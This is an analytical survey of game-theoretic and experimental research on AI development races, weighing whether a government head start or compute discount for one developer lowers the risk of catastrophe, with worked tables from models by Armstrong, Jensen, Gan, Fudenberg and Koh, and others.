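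The version that best fits a publicly announced head start is the one in which everybody knows everybody's capability. The most capable team always wins, but the team in second place limits how safe it can afford to be. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by more than the whole of the lead, so the most it can expect from winning is s − lead. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − enmity). Overtaking is the better choice if

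s − lead > s × (1 − enmity)

which simplifies to s > lead / enmity. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the second team to overtake it:

winner's safety = lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 1, the leader can spend at most its lead on safety. This makes precise the argument that a developer needs to be well ahead before it can take its time.

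Now suppose the backer prefers a lab with a capability of 0.6, the leading lab has 0.8, and enmity is 1. If the backer does nothing, the leader is ahead by 0.2, chooses a safety level of 0.2, and has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Suppose instead that the backer adds to the preferred lab's capability.

| Head start for the preferred lab | Who is ahead | Lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
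|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original leader | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | Original leader | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | Preferred lab | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | Preferred lab | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.7 | Preferred lab | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.2 | Preferred lab | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |

A head start of 0.2 is the worst possible choice because it closes the gap exactly, and both labs then abandon all their precautions. At 0.4 the danger is back to its original level, with the preferred lab now in front. The policy is better than doing nothing only if the head start exceeds 0.4, twice the original gap. A backer that intends to give 0.7 but runs out of funding or loses its nerve at 0.2 will have made the race much more dangerous.

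The pace of the help therefore matters as well as the amount. A government that built data centres for the preferred lab over several years would move it through the most dangerous part of the table before it reached the safer part. The model doesn't include time, so we can't use it to estimate how much damage a brief period of close competition would do. Still, a backer that could deliver the help in one large step would have good reason to do so.

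With more than two labs, the break-even head start is the preferred lab's distance from first place plus the original lead. Above that point, the preferred lab ends up further ahead of the next lab than the original leader was. Suppose two labs are almost level at 0.80 and 0.79, and the preferred lab is again at 0.6. The leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.01, so there is hardly any safety to lose, and any head start above 0.21 is an improvement. Helping a trailing lab is therefore most dangerous when one careless company has a comfortable lead, and much less dangerous when several labs are already close together at the front.

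In the two-lab example, enmity affects how much safety a given lead allows, but not the break-even point. A lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.5 if enmity is 0.8. Rivals who believe the government has rigged the competition may come to resent the winner more, and the backer would then need to provide a larger lead for the same level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity directly by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

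They also found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a disaster more likely. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give a zero chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. This complicates the policy, because a government would struggle to hide a head start large enough to work.

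Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to the assumption that even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. In their model, winning depends partly on chance. Public knowledge leads teams that are close to cut corners and teams that are far apart to compete less, and when chance matters enough, the benefit outweighs the harm. Cutting corners is also less attractive in their model when chance matters more, because it improves the odds of winning by less. The complete loss of safety at a tie is therefore an extreme case. A close race would still be the most dangerous, but nearly tied developers would probably keep some of their precautions.

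### From less racing to less danger

The all-pay auction and the lottery predict how much developers spend, but neither includes any danger, so connecting spending with disasters takes a further argument. Gan provides one by separating the contest for the prize from the hazard that all developers share. In a scenario with three developers and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest but keeping the shared hazard closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule on research. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the shared hazard is removed first, and its average share over both orders is 65 percent. If that is roughly right, a backer who weakens the contest addresses the larger part of the problem, though Gan fits the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed and does not measure it.

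Putting less effort into capability research may also delay progress less than one would expect. When a developer in Gan's scenario halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research, from 50 to 25 percent, it reaches the final level of capability in 22.1 months instead of 18. Its total compute keeps growing in the meantime, so it has more compute at each stage than a faster developer would. The extra months lower the hazard only if safety research makes enough progress during them. Otherwise, they could mean spending longer with a dangerous system.

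A developer that loses the race could also build a system that does serious harm. For this reason, Emery and colleagues consider it extreme that Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. When Emery and colleagues also count the losers' precautions, the race becomes more dangerous, partly because developers who are behind tend to cut more corners and partly because each developer relies on the others to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who trailed were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A head start may therefore reduce the risk from the leader's haste while the world remains exposed to the haste of a desperate rival still in the race.

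Polborn's *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) gives another reason to worry about the rivals who remain. In its model, the competitive activity itself creates the danger, and everyone chooses the same level of it in equilibrium, even if they value the prize differently. Only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes them less reckless, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams usually make the race more dangerous. The effect of driving some rivals out therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from the competitive activity itself, leaving one careful developer and one reckless one could be especially dangerous.

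A head start can take away the pressure that comes from rivals, but even a developer with no competitors left would not necessarily stop developing its technology. In an all-pay auction, a contestant who is sure of the prize has nothing to gain from more effort, but an AI company can usually earn more with a better system. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two competing companies always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and that the monopolist continues until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk of disaster.

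The calculations above also treat the developers' positions as fixed and known. A real backer has to estimate how far behind its preferred lab is, and an error matters most near a tie. In the two-lab example, a backer who believed the gap was 0.1 might give a head start of 0.25, expecting a lead of 0.15. If the true gap was 0.2, the lead would be only 0.05, and the chance of disaster would be 95 percent instead of 80. The positions also change during the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a possible outcome in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing.

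The most important assumption for the policy in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that all teams are equally careful. Given the same lead and the same enmity, any of them would take the same precautions. A backer who believed this would have no reason to choose the lab at 0.6. Giving the leader a head start of 0.2 would double its lead to 0.4 and immediately cut the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. The lab at 0.6 would need a head start of 0.6, three times as much, to produce the same result. Supporting the lab that is behind makes sense only if, with the same lead, it would take enough extra care to justify the larger head start.

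## How much more careful must the favoured developer be?

Jensen and colleagues built the most relevant model for judging how much extra care would justify a backer's help. In it, developers can differ in how careful they are, and a backer can sell compute to one of them at a discount. The model gives no single threshold. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the more careful developer is safer than helping its rival, provided the difference in care is large enough. If any developer can cause one, helping the more careful developer may be the worse choice.

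### How the model works

Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, which it produces according to two formulas:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety work and at performance work. The exponents α and β set how fast the returns diminish. At 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double its result. The exponent θ represents the safety tax. If θ is 0, a more capable system is no harder to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer devotes more resources to safety, and if θ is 2, safety falls to a quarter.

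"Safety" here means the odds against causing a disaster. A developer with a safety of 9 has nine-to-one odds, or a 90 percent chance, of not causing a disaster. The formula for performance is based on many experiments with neural networks. Jensen and colleagues had much less evidence for the safety formula, mainly a few benchmarks on which safety improved with compute in a similar way.

The contest is a lottery:

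chance of winning = own performance ÷ total performance of all developers

The prize is worth 1, and a disaster costs each developer an amount d on top of the lost prize. A developer tries to maximise

chance of winning without a disaster − (d × chance of a disaster) − cost of its compute

Jensen and colleagues consider two assumptions about who can cause the disaster. Under independent risks, any developer can cause it, including those that lose the race. If two developers are each 90 percent safe, the world has an 81 percent chance of avoiding disaster (0.9 × 0.9). Under winner-only risk, which Armstrong and colleagues also assumed, only the winner's system can cause the disaster, so the chance of avoiding it is 90 percent.

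### When cheaper compute makes everyone less safe

If the developers are identical and pay the same price, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely only when

θ > α/β

To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer gets four times as much compute for both performance and safety. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would also double its safety, but the better performance divides safety by 2^θ. With θ at 0.5, safety rises by about 40 percent. With θ at 1, the two effects cancel, and with θ at 2, safety halves, so a developer that was 80 percent safe becomes 67 percent safe. It could prevent this by moving compute from performance to safety, but in equilibrium the developers do not move enough.

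A backer that wants to make compute cheaper therefore needs to know how quickly systems become harder to secure as they improve. If the safety tax is steep, a tax on everyone's compute would reduce the danger and a general subsidy would increase it.

### A discount for one of two equal developers

Jensen and colleagues also find that, if developers lose something in a disaster (d is above 0), a backer can make the probability of disaster as low as it wants by giving one developer a large enough discount on compute. Once compute is almost free for the favoured developer, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend heavily on safety without losing the race.

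A small discount on compute for one developer can raise the overall risk. When two developers are identical, a small discount for one changes the risk about half as much as the same discount for both. So if cheaper compute for everyone would raise the risk, so would a small discount for one developer.

The table gives the equilibrium for one example, in which the risks are independent, α = β = 0.5, θ = 2, A = 5, and B, d and the full price of compute all equal 1.

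| Price the favoured developer pays | Its chance of winning | Its risk of causing a disaster | Rival's risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | 50% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| A half | 56% | 5.2% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| A quarter | 61% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 10.1% |
| A tenth | 67% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 9.9% |
| A hundredth | 79% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 8.3% |

Most of the early increase in risk comes from the favoured developer itself, which uses some of the cheap compute to build a more capable system that is harder to secure. Overall risk does not return to its starting level until the discount reaches about 95 percent. A lower safety tax would make the policy look better, and at a θ of 1 or below the initial increase disappears. But the steep safety tax that makes a moderate discount counterproductive is also the reason for wanting a careful leader.

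### Helping the more productive developer

Suppose one developer is better at turning compute into performance (it has a higher B) and the two are otherwise identical. With independent risks, the backer should help the weaker developer if the safety tax is low and the stronger one if the tax is high. With winner-only risk, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, that is, unless capability makes safety far easier.

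A discount for the stronger developer widens its lead over the weaker one. If safety is cheap, this is unhelpful because the weaker developer responds by cutting corners it otherwise wouldn't. If safety is expensive, both developers are already reluctant to pay for it, and a wider lead at least reduces the pressure on the stronger one to cut corners. Helping the weaker developer does little good in that case, because it remains under the same kind of pressure.

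These comparisons assume that the backer will help somebody. Jensen and colleagues considered a case in which one developer was twice as productive as the other and the backer offered compute at half price. The best policy was to help only the stronger developer when the safety tax was moderately high, and to help neither when it was higher still.

### A developer that thinks safety is harder

In their main result about careful developers, Jensen and colleagues treat care as the belief that safety is expensive. The careful developer thinks A is low and its rival thinks A is high, though both are actually equally good at safety work. In their example, the careful developer's estimate is correct and the rival is too optimistic.

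Under winner-only risk, giving the discount to the careful developer is always safer than giving it to the rival if the two beliefs are far enough apart. If they are closer, the safer choice depends on the other values in the model and may be to help the rival.

This result compares a discount for one developer with the same discount for the other, so the backer can't use it to decide whether to offer a discount at all. The next table adds the option of offering no discount. It assumes winner-only risk and a half-price offer, with α and β at 0.5, θ at 2, the true A at 10, and B and the full price at 1. For simplicity, d is 0, so a developer loses only the prize in a disaster.

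| How far the rival overestimates A | Risk with no discount | Risk with a discount for the careful developer | Risk with a discount for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.6% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| 10 times | 10.9% | 11.1% | 12.7% |
| 100 times | 18.0% | 17.4% | 21.6% |

In every row, helping the careful developer is safer than helping its rival. But it is safer than doing nothing only if the rival overestimates A by more than a certain factor, which lies between 10 and 20. If the rival overestimates A by only a factor of 2, the backer is better off keeping its money.

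The discount has two opposing effects. In the first row, it raises the careful developer's chance of winning from 49 to 56 percent, which reduces the risk of disaster because that developer builds the safer system. But it also makes both systems more dangerous. The careful developer's risk of causing a disaster if it wins rises from 6.6 to 7.3 percent, and the rival's from 8.5 to 8.9 percent. Because the two developers' risks are so similar, changing the likely winner lowers the overall risk by less than the extra danger raises it. In the last row, the rival would cause a disaster in more than a quarter of its wins, so making it less likely to win has a large benefit.

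Other values would give different thresholds, and nobody has measured θ or A for a real developer, but the example shows how demanding the condition can be. A backer would have to show that a rival was badly wrong about safety, which is a stronger claim than saying its favourite is the most responsible developer.

Jensen and colleagues found that the result fails under independent risks, however far apart the beliefs are. A careless developer can then cause the disaster even if it loses, so making the careful one more likely to win does not protect anybody from it.

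This problem is most extreme in Polborn's model, where a player that takes extra care weakens its position in the contest without making the world any safer. The most reckless player alone determines how much restraint everyone can sustain.

In Polborn's worked example, winning the prize is worth a tenth as much to the most reckless player as avoiding a catastrophe. With two players, the formula gives a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if strength counts moderately in the contest, and 42 percent if it counts ten times as much. These figures stay the same even if the other player hardly cares about winning. In this model, a backer could not reduce the risk by choosing a more careful favourite unless the help drove the most reckless competitor out of the contest.

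### A developer that fears disaster more

A more careful developer could also be one that minds a disaster more, which means it has a higher d. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues give two developers different values of d and find that helping the less careful one is often safer.

The next table gives an example, assuming independent risks. The careful developer has a d of 2 and its rival has a d of 1. α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1, A is 10, and B and the full price are both 1.

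| Who pays half price | Careful developer's chance of winning | Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 46% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 14.7% |
| The careful developer | 54% | 6.6% | 8.8% | 14.8% |
| The rival | 38% | 6.6% | 8.1% | 14.2% |

The reason is that the less careful developer is quicker to give up safety when it is losing. A discount for the careful developer puts its rival under more pressure, so the rival cuts safety, and the careful developer's extra spending may not make up for that. A discount for the rival eases that pressure, and the careful developer gives up little safety even when it falls behind.

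This result complicates the case for rewarding responsible companies, because a developer that can be trusted to stay careful under pressure has less need of protection from it. But at higher values of θ, helping the careful developer can be better, especially if safety work is productive and performance work is not. In one comparison, Jensen and colleagues found that helping the rival was better at every level of θ under independent risks, but only at modestly high levels under winner-only risk.

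The two definitions of care are hard to tell apart in practice. A company may spend heavily on safety because it believes the work is difficult or because it is more afraid of a disaster, and its budget alone would not show which. Yet under some conditions, the best policy in the model for one kind of company is the opposite of the best policy for the other.

### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues tested their four claims numerically instead of proving them. Their program starts with a guess at each developer's spending and repeatedly adjusts each one to the best response to the others until nothing changes. They checked each claim at many combinations of parameter values, concentrating on those they thought most realistic. They regard the claims as robust observations about the model but acknowledge that a finite number of tests can't establish them for every case.

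Developers in the model cannot enter or leave the race. A rival facing an overwhelming disadvantage cuts its spending but never closes, sells itself or finds a new sponsor. Developers also make all their decisions at once, so a leader cannot build up an advantage first and use it to improve safety later, as supporters of a head start hope. Everybody knows what everybody else believes, and the backer knows exactly whom it is helping. The model also omits what the discount costs the backer, which matters if the policy works only when compute is nearly free.

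Jensen and colleagues note that a large enough discount is guaranteed to make disaster arbitrarily unlikely only if developers want performance solely in order to win. If a developer also values progress for its own sake, for example because it wants advanced AI to arrive sooner, the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Frontier developers do seem to value progress apart from winning, since a better system usually earns more even without competition, and many of the people building these systems are eager to see what they can do.

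Jensen and colleagues point out that a developer that cared only about safety would avoid most of these difficulties. They also suggest studying contracts in which a developer commits to a certain level of safety in return for cheaper compute. If such a contract were enforceable, a backer would have less need to judge how careful the developer was.

### Fewer companies, or a careful public one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ask a related question about the whole industry: how many companies should be racing, and how much each should have to spend. *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) describes an earlier version of their model. In that version, chance partly determines when each company finishes. The probability of catastrophe depends on how the first company to reach AGI balanced speed and safety, and a catastrophe harms every company.

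Splitting the same total resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes catastrophe more likely. In the earlier version, having more rivals weakens each company's reason to hurry, because its own speed has less effect on who wins. But a company suffers the penalty for its own haste only if it finishes first, which is less likely with more rivals, and this second effect outweighs the first.

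Whether extra resources help depends on the number of companies. Below a critical number, companies expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them even if they stayed out. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that when there are only a few companies, giving them more resources may improve safety, since they can then pay for safety work as well as new capabilities. Dziuda suggests there that the number of competitors should be limited first, and the remaining ones then supported.

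This is more favourable to a subsidy than the first claim of Jensen and colleagues, but it applies to support for every remaining company, not to a discount for one. The order of the two steps would matter a great deal, because a government that handed out compute while many companies were still competing would raise the danger it hoped to reduce.

The option closest to favouring a careful developer is a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and also lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. It has an advantage over subsidising a company because the government sets the project's aim directly and doesn't have to infer from outside how much a company cares about safety. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find only that consolidation and cautious public entry can improve welfare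 in some environments. A public project adds another competitor, and a government that became impatient could push it to race too.

### One careful developer or one rule for all

Favouring one developer also has to be compared with restraining all of them. Gan makes part of this comparison in the three-developer scenario mentioned earlier, which covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. When the developers race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. When a common rule makes them all devote the same share of compute to capability research, with the share chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

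Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he says they are not estimates of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent. The model cannot reproduce a race at the assumed speed if the period is very short or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than the common rule. Suppose one of the three adopts the research share that the common rule would set. Its two rivals slow down only a little, cutting their research share from 50 percent of their compute to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the common rule would achieve.

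| Research share | Risk if one developer adopts it | Risk if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

The policy in the last row is unrealistic, because a research share of 0.06 percent means almost stopping. Gan calculates that if a rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent. A politically plausible common rule would therefore reduce the risk by much less than the headline figures, though still by more than one developer nearly stopping on its own.

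The difference arises from what each developer counts as its own loss. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks over the whole period. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it would cut this total by at least 8.3 percentage points, because the developer bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and the delay would make it less likely to win the prize. Under a common rule, developers accept the month for a cut as small as 0.25 points, because they count all of the danger and no developer gains on another.

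Gan's restrained developer receives no help from a backer, so this is not quite a test of a head start, but his formula for the contest gives a rough idea of what one would add. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level, and each rival still has a better than one-in-five chance. The contest's reward for arriving a month sooner is worth 2.5 percent of a developer's expected payoff when all three are level. The year's lead lowers this to 2.3 percent for each rival and 2.1 percent for the leader. Even a year's lead would therefore leave most of the competitive pressure in place, and the favoured developer would need its own reasons to slow down.

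Removing a competitor has a larger effect. With two developers instead of three, each puts only 11 percent of its compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, lower than the 57 percent Gan finds when one of three developers almost stops. A head start that made one rival leave the race might therefore do more good than one that only gave the favoured developer more time.

In a more hopeful model described by UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down if one developer slows down enough, but only weakly. A small slowdown may even make them speed up if the prize is modest compared with what they stand to lose. The case for favouring a careful developer as an example to the others depends heavily on how strongly they respond,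 and neither model establishes that with data.

A common rule also has weaknesses. Gan argues that a voluntary version would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. He adds that a developer gains by cheating secretly even when all the others comply. The rule also has to limit how fast developers advance. If every developer had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety but could choose its own research share, they would race harder, raising research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only to 54 percent. A backer would face the same problem if it required its favourite to do more safety work but did not limit its speed.

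Developers might also restrain themselves without a rule if they saw enough danger. Gan assumes that each developer chooses one research share and keeps to it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let two companies change speed at any moment. In their model, the companies race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader eventually pauses, even though it cares only about profit. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety research and greater weight on future profits both make restraint easier to sustain.

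In that model, the companies are equally careful, and whether they hold back depends on the danger they face. A backer might therefore achieve more by paying for safety research that every company could use than by looking for the most careful company. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, since a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. A backer that helped its favourite in secret could create the same problem.

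## Would rivals give up, take bigger risks or catch up?

Rivals tend to give up when they see no way to ever get ahead, and AI developers usually have several ways. In most of the models discussed so far, developers choose their effort once. Real developers can watch a competitor pull ahead and then respond, so a backer also has to consider how rivals will act in the months after it steps in. Economists studied this question in the 1980s through patent races, in which firms pay for research over a long period and the first to make a discovery takes the whole reward.

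### Why a small lead can end a patent race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny lead can make a competitor withdraw. In their simplest model, two firms do research at the same fixed speed, but one starts slightly earlier. Each month of research adds to a firm's experience, which raises its chance of making the discovery the following month. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both firms' research.

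The argument works backwards from a late point in the race.

1. Research loses money at first, because an inexperienced firm's chance of success is too small to cover its monthly costs. After enough time, a firm can expect to make a profit from then on, even if its competitor never quits.
2. The early starter reaches this point first, and after that nothing can drive it out.
3. At that moment the late starter still expects a loss from carrying on, so it would quit.
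4. The late starter can foresee all this. It could only have made a profit if the early starter had quit, which is not going to happen, so it drops out at the beginning.

A lead of one day would be enough to make the late starter give up. The result holds even if research is unpredictable. If the late starter stayed in, it would have almost the same chance of winning as the leader, but its expected winnings would not cover its costs.

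Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, reached a similar conclusion about a race between two players. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor, and any effect of competition on its behaviour is limited to the first stage of the race. This is only partly reassuring for a backer, because a company without competitors may still move too fast to be safe.

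In that model, who wins depends on each player's starting distance from the finish line, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A head start only shortens one developer's distance, so a rival that is more efficient or values the prize more could still be the likely winner.

Both results also depend on what the companies can earn. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, a follower withdraws because the two firms can't both expect a profit from staying in. If they could, no lead would deter either of them. The second-best AI developer still has paying customers, which makes it less likely to quit than the loser of a patent race. The model of Fudenberg and Koh, in which a follower keeps racing while the leader pauses, gives followers strong reasons to continue because the race has no end, each company's profit grows with its own capability, and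 development has no direct cost. Since real development is extremely expensive, actual followers are probably less persistent than the ones in that model but more persistent than the patent racers.

### What changes when a follower can jump ahead

A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it could take the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a model in which research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design, and every firm learns when a rival completes the first. The less experienced firm may get lucky, complete the preliminary invention first and take the lead, and the original leader may then quit.

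The follower's response then depends on the costs and the odds. It may drop out at once, compete for a limited time, or keep competing indefinitely unless the leader finishes the first stage early. It stays in the race only if it has some chance of taking the lead, and a small chance of winning while still behind isn't enough.

AI development seems closer to this race than to the one-stage version, because a developer has to make many separate advances in training methods, data and hardware. A company whose current systems are behind could still be the first to find a better way of training the next ones. A head start in chips would help most at stages where finishing first depends on the amount of compute, and less at stages that depend on a new idea.

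Followers can also gain ground because the leader doesn't know how much progress they are making. In a third model, by Fudenberg and colleagues, each firm can advance one step per period, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost. Firms see each other's progress only after the period ends, so a step is roughly the ground a firm can gain before its competitor finds out.

Suppose the prize is worth 10, a steady step costs 1 and a sprint of two steps costs 3. If both firms would finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an equal chance. When the leader is one step from the finish, the equilibrium is as follows.

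| Follower's position | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Sprints | Sprints |
| One step behind | Sprints 40% of the time, otherwise keeps a steady pace | Sprints 40% of the time, otherwise gives up |
| Two or more steps behind | Keeps a steady pace | Gives up |

A two-step lead makes the follower quit and lets the leader slow down, as supporters of a head start hope. If both firms have two steps left, they sprint to the end in one period and spend a total of 6. If one firm has two steps left and the other has four, the leader takes two periods to finish and total spending is only 2.

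With a lead of one step, the backer can't count on either firm slowing down. A larger prize makes this worse, because a firm one step behind keeps competing for more of the race and the leader becomes more likely to sprint. It doesn't bring a firm that is two steps behind back into the race.

When developers see a competitor's progress sooner, each step in the race is smaller, so a smaller lead is enough to end it. Secrecy has the opposite effect because it gives followers room to catch up unseen. Fudenberg and Koh point out that AI companies often have stronger systems in private use than the ones they sell. A backer that wanted rivals to give up would therefore have reason to make every developer disclose its progress, though detailed disclosures would also make the leader easier to copy.

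The models differ on who slows down. In the all-pay auction between equals, a small head start reduced the favoured developer's effort far more than its rival's. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a two-stage race that depends partly on luck. They found that both firms work less hard when one is ahead than when they are tied, but that the leader works harder than the follower. That is less encouraging for a backer that is counting on its favoured developer to take its time.

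### How people behave in laboratory races

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested the step-by-step race in an experiment. Participants played ten races, some starting level and some with one player ahead. They invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind, and those who started behind won less often. These results broadly match the theory's predictions.

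The followers did not give up as fully as predicted, though. In theory, players waste no effort when they start from unequal positions. In the experiment they wasted some, although significantly less than when they started level. A 2002 experiment by Zizzo was less favourable to the theory. Kassab and Xie report that leaders did not invest more than followers, and that investment did not change with the gap as the model predicted.

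*Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) reports the closest test of the all-pay auction. In pairs, 180 students in Abu Dhabi bid for a prize of 20 dirhams over two rounds. The higher total bid won, and both players paid everything they had bid. After the first round, players learned something about their opponent's bid (its exact amount, in one version), so the difference between the two first bids worked as a head start in the second. Each student played 20 games against changing opponents.

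The theory's predictions for the second round come from the formulas used earlier to calculate the efforts of two evenly matched developers. The next table compares these predictions with the averages implied by Goel and colleagues' statistical estimates. It covers the version with exact information and assumes that the player who is behind bid nothing in the first round. All amounts are shares of the prize.

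| Lead | Leader's effort, predicted | Leader's effort, estimated | Follower's effort, predicted | Follower's effort, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that the discouragement effect is weaker than predicted and appears only when the head start is not too small. In their estimates, bids did not fall until the lead was worth more than about a fifth of the prize. Most of the shortfall came from the leaders, who were in the position that the backer wants its favoured developer to occupy. With a lead worth half the prize, the theory predicted that leaders would cut their bids to 0.13, but they bid about 0.40, while followers bid roughly as predicted.

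These numbers are rough. The equations explain only one or two percent of the variation in bids, and the researchers added the hypotheses about discouragement after registering their plans for the study. The players also created their own leads, and someone who bid a lot in the first round might have bid a lot in the second whatever the gap. Leaders given their advantage by someone else might relax more, which Goel and colleagues suggest testing.

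The researchers also found that followers were about 7 percentage points less likely to stop bidding in the second round for each extra tenth of the prize they had bid in the first. That money was gone whether they continued or not, so it should not have affected their decision. AI developers that have paid for data centres may be just as reluctant to stop. They would also have a sound reason to continue, since a finished data centre costs much less to keep using than it did to build. A head start should therefore discourage rivals more if it comes before they make their largest investments.

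### When rivals take bigger risks

A rival that stays in the race may try to catch up by being less careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled this choice for two countries, one of which is behind. Each can deploy a new technology before learning how to limit its dangers, which fall on both countries.

If the countries are only moderately hostile to each other, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind, it gambles on cutting corners to gain an advantage. In that case, catching up reduces the shared danger because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

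The same head start could have opposite effects on two different rivals. Keeping a moderately hostile rival behind also keeps it from deploying anything dangerous. But a modest head start over a bitter enemy could leave that enemy in the most dangerous position, close enough to gamble but too far behind to win safely. The backer would need to create a lead large enough to make the gamble pointless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most dangerous position is instead an exact tie, but a small lead over a hostile rival is dangerous in both models.

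*Safety Not Guaranteed* also identifies a problem with sharing safety research. When competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer also makes competitors more willing to use them, which may cancel some or all of the benefit. If a favoured developer used its lead to do safety research and published the results, this effect could reduce the safety gain.

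*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence on how people who are behind treat risk, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The experiment paired participants recruited online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, a participant chose between Safe development, which moved the company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward by 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

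The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units. Each Unsafe choice increased the risk of a setback that would wipe out the player's earnings. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The two main predictions the researchers registered in advance were that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The findings about race position come from analysis the researchers did after these results, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

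In that analysis, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, where the conventional limit is 0.05) when the model adjusted for each participant's first choice, and it was not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113).

For participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Simpler analyses that ignore these differences in history don't show that being ahead made people less likely to choose Unsafe. The data therefore give only slight support to the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

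The design may also have encouraged trailing players to gamble. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a losing player risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless it led to a win or tie. A real developer could cause a serious accident without ever taking the lead. The experiment also left out harm to others, which is the main reason to worry about unsafe AI.

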